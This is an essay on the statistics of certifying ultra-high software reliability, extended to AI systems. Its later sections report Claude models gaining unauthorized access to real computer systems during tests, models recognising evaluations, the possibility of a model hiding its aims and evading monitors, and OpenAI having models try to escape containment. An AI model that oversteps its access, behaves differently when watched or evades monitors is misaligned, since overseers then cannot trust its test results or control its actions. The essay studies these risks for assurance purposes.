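The British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Testing can support about that rate, since 95% confidence in it takes 30,000 demands without a failure. Designers reach lower overall failure rates by adding separate protection systems. But requirements have become stricter, from a failure probability of 10^−7 per demand for the protection system of Sizewell B to 10^−9 by 2011 for the proposed UK version of the EPR reactor.

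In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini deny setting 10^−4 or 10^−5 as a universal limit, though later papers often implied that they had. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate much longer tests. With longer tests, doubts shift to the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle can't recognise some kind of failure, running more tests with it won't reduce that chance.

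Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flying hours, but for software they certify the development process instead of a measured failure rate. The standard they use, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data, on the grounds that the available methods don't deserve confidence. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the standard requires more verification, and more independence between developers and verifiers, as the software becomes more critical. Littlewood and Strigini criticized an earlier version of the standard, arguing that following good practice falls far short of showing that software meets such a requirement.

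Daniels and Tudor defend the approach by pointing to its record. In nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service has been destroyed because software written to the standard failed to implement its requirements. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would take about 37 years to log the three billion failure-free hours needed to support a failure rate of 10^−9 per hour with 95% confidence. The record is impressive but falls somewhat short of that figure. Because it pools many programs, it is better evidence for the standard than for any new program. It also excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

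Daniels and Tudor also argue that most statistical estimates of software reliability rest on the false assumption that a program is equally likely to fail on every run. A program that mishandles leap days and starts running on 1 March 2016 would run without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, then fail the next day. The formula t0/(t0 + t) would have given it a 99.9% chance of running without failure that day. Similarly, running a million copies for an hour each can't reveal a bug that takes two hours to appear.

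Ladkin and Littlewood accept that the conditions are strict. The operational profile must be exactly the same in use as in the test, testers must notice every failure, and earlier runs must not affect later ones. A reactor protection program that restarts from the same state after each demand can meet these conditions, but an operating system's logs generally can't. In one assessment they describe, the developer insisted that the software didn't depend on GPS signals, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

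These objections make ultra-high reliability harder to demonstrate, because a failure-free run may be even weaker evidence than the formulas suggest. Daniels and Tudor would rely more on better requirements and on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. Confidence in such proofs should depend partly on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting those figures.

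## What testing can certify about AI systems

Writers on AI safety don't seem to have cited the 1999 paper, so applying it to AI systems is an inference, but they do use closely related results. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites Bishop and Bloomfield's version of the bound as a tool for claims of modest reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) starts from Adams's mainframe data and the statistics of failure-free testing.

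If a language model correctly answers all of 10,000 independent test prompts, its developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that still allows about 300,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the model will average less than one failure a day, they would need to test it on about three billion prompts without a failure, and they would need a reliable way to check three billion answers.

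The formula for an observer with no other knowledge, t0/(t0 + t), is just as discouraging. If a model has passed all its tests and will get 100 times as much use as testing, it has about a 1% chance of never failing. After 10,000 successful tests, its chance of handling a billion uses on its first day without failing is about one in 100,000.

These figures apply to whatever the testers count as a failure. Most wrong answers do little harm, so developers may care only about the dangerous ones. Brady and colleagues note that their equations also hold for a single class of bugs, such as those that could kill someone, if the class contains enough bugs.

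### Driverless cars

The calculation is easiest for driverless cars, because a fatal crash is hard to miss and everyone measures exposure in miles. The United States has a little over ten fatal crashes per billion miles, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. To be 95% confident that a driverless car has no more than ten per billion miles, its makers would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, makes the same calculation with a slightly higher rate and arrives at 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night.

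Commercial driverless taxi services have since made miles much easier to collect. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They found about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than expected from human drivers in the same areas.

This is good evidence about serious injuries but not about deaths. At ten fatal accidents per billion miles, human drivers would have had about 0.6 fatal accidents over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 57% chance of none. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but this assumes that fatal crashes have much the same causes as the more common ones. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for taxis that work in selected cities.

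The public may expect driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's traffic deaths from 3,200 a year to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused those 320. They therefore consider it plausible that driverless cars will need to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a 100-fold improvement would take 30 billion miles without a fatal crash, over 500 times the distance in the Waymo study.

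### Bugs and repairs in a language model

The bound starts from a list of bugs, each with a fixed probability that a random test triggers it. In a language model, programmers can't trace a failure to a faulty line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together. The model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. This randomness doesn't affect the proof, which only needs each bug's probability to be fixed.

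Counting the bugs is harder. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. If every failing combination of request and format is a separate bug, a model could have millions. With a million bugs and 10,000 tests, the formula N0/(et) gives a limit of 37 failures per test, which guarantees nothing. If a few underlying causes explain all these failures, N0 is small and the floor is useful. But finding those causes would require understanding the model's inner workings, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for now.

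Tests may not be independent, since a model's earlier answers in a conversation influence its later ones. Suppose 10,000 test answers come from 500 conversations, each of which goes entirely well or entirely badly. The answers then count as only 500 independent tests, and even a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate as high as 6 in 1,000.

The bound also assumes that a repair removes one bug and adds none. Brady and colleagues mention a weaker version in which repairs are only 85% effective, so that dN = −0.85E dt. More generally, if each failure leads on average to a net removal of c bugs, the same derivation with S = N + cEt gives

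E ≤ N0/(ct),

as long as repairs never raise the overall failure rate. At 85% effectiveness, the guaranteed MTTF is only 15% lower. If repairs add as many bugs as they remove, c is zero and the guarantee disappears.

Programmers keep c close to one by rerunning their old tests after every change. AI developers can do this too, but retraining a model to correct one answer changes numbers that the model also uses for other answers, so new failures may appear far from anything the tests cover. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. Any bugs that retraining introduces weren't there during the earlier tests, so developers can't simply carry over the old value of t.

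Retraining can also make c much greater than one, which is the best reason to think that AI systems could improve faster than ordinary software. Fixing the leap-day bug in a payroll program fixes nothing else, but training a model to refuse one dangerous request may teach it to refuse thousands of similar ones that nobody has tested. If each repair removes 100 bugs on average, the floor is 100 times higher. If each repair instead removes 1% of the remaining failure rate, including the part due to very rare bugs, reliability grows exponentially with the number of repairs, and 1,000 repairs reduce the failure rate about 23,000-fold.

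The evidence is mixed on how far real repairs generalise in this way. Zhou and colleagues, whose 2024 study Zhao describes, compared several families of models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. The trained models were more often correct and more consistent across different prompts. They also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible, some of which human participants failed to spot.

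### Failures nobody notices

Developers can only repair the failures they notice. If they notice each failure with probability q, t tests count as only qt tests, and the floor on reliability falls in proportion. Testing gives no floor for a kind of failure that nobody ever notices.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

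Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company came across transcripts the search had missed. These contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

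The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic missed a similar incident. However, the reviewer was also a Claude model, and it may have overlooked behaviour that Claude models tend to consider acceptable. As Zhao points out, agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share. The searches also don't give a failure rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, and the difference comes almost entirely from which transcripts Anthropic counted.

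### Tests that differ from use

Bishop calculated how much a change in the operational profile can weaken the bound. In his example, a program runs ten lines of code and then takes one of two branches, each ten lines long. During testing it takes the first branch 99% of the time. If customers use the two branches equally, the second branch runs 50 times as often as in testing, and the bound on the whole program's failure rate rises 17-fold. If testers had divided their tests equally between the branches, the bound would have stayed the same however customers used the program.

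Testers of ordinary software can partly protect themselves by testing rarely used code, although Bishop found that loops, subroutines and linked decisions make a perfectly balanced test unlikely. A language model has no comparable set of branches to balance. Its failure rate can also differ greatly between groups of users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the easier set would see a failure rate of about 13%, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 41%.

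Hostile users are a more extreme case, because they look for inputs that make the model fail. A prompt that ordinary users would send once in a billion times adds almost nothing to the failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a security evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 failed 26% of the tests and DeepSeek's R1 failed all of them, and they contrast these figures with the far lower failure rates that critical systems require. But a security test measures how easily attackers succeed, so its failure rate isn't comparable with one from ordinary use.

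A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human participants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its safety argument, the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

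A model that can recognise tests may still behave well outside them, but one that misbehaved only when it saw no sign of a test would be like a program with a branch that testers never run. Bishop's calculation divides how often a branch runs in use by how often it ran in testing. For this branch the divisor is zero, so no number of tests would set a floor on the model's reliability. Developers would have to make their tests indistinguishable from real use, monitor real use, or find evidence inside the model.

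### Searching for rare failures

Random prompts are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends concentrating tests on the conditions where they are most informative. AI models can do much of this work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes using one model to find tens of thousands of failures in another, though the method isn't guaranteed to find all the critical ones. *CART* (2026) uses each test's result to help choose the next, and found more failures than a fixed set of prompts in every model with a baseline for comparison.

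A search of this kind doesn't show how often a model will fail in use, as *CART* acknowledges. Testers can sometimes estimate this by importance sampling, which means testing risky cases more often than they occur in use and then adjusting the results for the difference. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about drug doses, and the model gets 1% of these dangerously wrong but makes no dangerous errors elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 random prompts would probably reveal no failures. If all 10,000 are about drug doses, they produce about 100 failures, and multiplying the measured 1% by one in 1,000 gives the overall rate. The method depends on knowing which cases are risky. Zhao warns that reweighting can't make up for parts of the profile that testers left out.

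Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability, however small, that the model will respond in some harmful way. The highest of these probabilities rises regularly as they add prompts, and by extending the trend they could forecast behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. With 10,000 test prompts, the forecast would cover up to ten million prompts, or about 1% of a day's use at a billion prompts a day.

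This improves on the simple statistics by adding a premise. Butler and Finelli assumed that bug rates would continue along a straight line, and Jones and colleagues similarly assume that the most dangerous prompts will continue a trend. Jones and colleagues checked their assumption over a thousandfold range, which makes it more credible within that range, but this does not protect against a new kind of prompt missing from the sample.

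Mathematical proof would avoid sampling, and some researchers have proposed using it to build "Guaranteed Safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby consider these proposals speculative. Someone would first have to state formally what to prove, and "does no serious harm" is much harder to state than a limit on an aircraft's speed.

### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can also use early deployment as further testing. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a 2020 textbook chapter, Anderson observes that assurance increasingly depends on how long and how diligently a vendor will keep patching its product. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how early deployment can serve as testing for safety-critical systems. Engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no bugs, and then see it run for n hours without failing, can expect it to run for another 10n hours without failing. So 10,000 hours of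 testing could justify a first year in which a few copies run for a total of 100,000 hours. If that year passes without a failure, it provides evidence for a larger deployment in the second year.

For a language model, a tenfold increase at each stage would lead from 10,000 test prompts to a billion uses in five stages. But the factor of ten depends on the engineers' initial confidence. Without it, t0/(t0 + t) gives only a 9% chance of getting through a tenfold increase without a failure. Engineers normally get that confidence from understanding how a system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands AI systems well enough for that. Developers also change their models often, which weakens the evidence from earlier stages.

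Staged release is still useful when early failures are tolerable, since developers can fix the bugs behind them before many people are exposed. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Bishop in which fixing bugs in service greatly improves long-run safety, even if some fixes are imperfect. They don't extend this reasoning to systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible. For existential risks from very advanced AI, they tentatively suggest a failure rate of 10^−12 per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 340 million years of testing without a failure.

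Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative is to rely less on the AI. A simpler, conventionally engineered monitor intervenes when the system is about to do something dangerous, much like the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B. This works best when the monitor can recognise danger without using AI. A driverless car's monitor must detect other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning, and a chatbot's monitor must determine whether text is harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several different layers of protection and expect weaker assurance for general-purpose systems.

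### Safety cases and outside reviews

In aviation and nuclear power, test results are part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of older industries.

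OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a staged approach. The company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before public release. It requires a review before each move to wider use. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break the containment. This tests the containment, which is a narrower aim than certifying the model. A failed escape attempt is evidence that the containment works, but only against attackers no more capable than the models that tried.

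In its August 2026 report, Anthropic also uses tests as one part of a larger argument. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment, where a model pursues harmful aims across many situations, is very unlikely to have gone undetected. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It argues separately that monitoring would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if this conclusion were wrong.

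As with Littlewood and Rushby's two channels, an assessor would have to allow for common causes of failure before multiplying the two probabilities. For example, a model capable enough to hide its aims during testing might also be able to evade the monitors.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did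 neither.

Testers can avoid much of the difficulty of measuring rare failures by showing that a model isn't capable of a dangerous task. If it can't do the task even when they help it and give it every incentive, they don't need billions of prompts to show that it rarely will. They must still establish that the model isn't hiding what it can do, and repeat the tests as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for Anthropic's models as of 15 July. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
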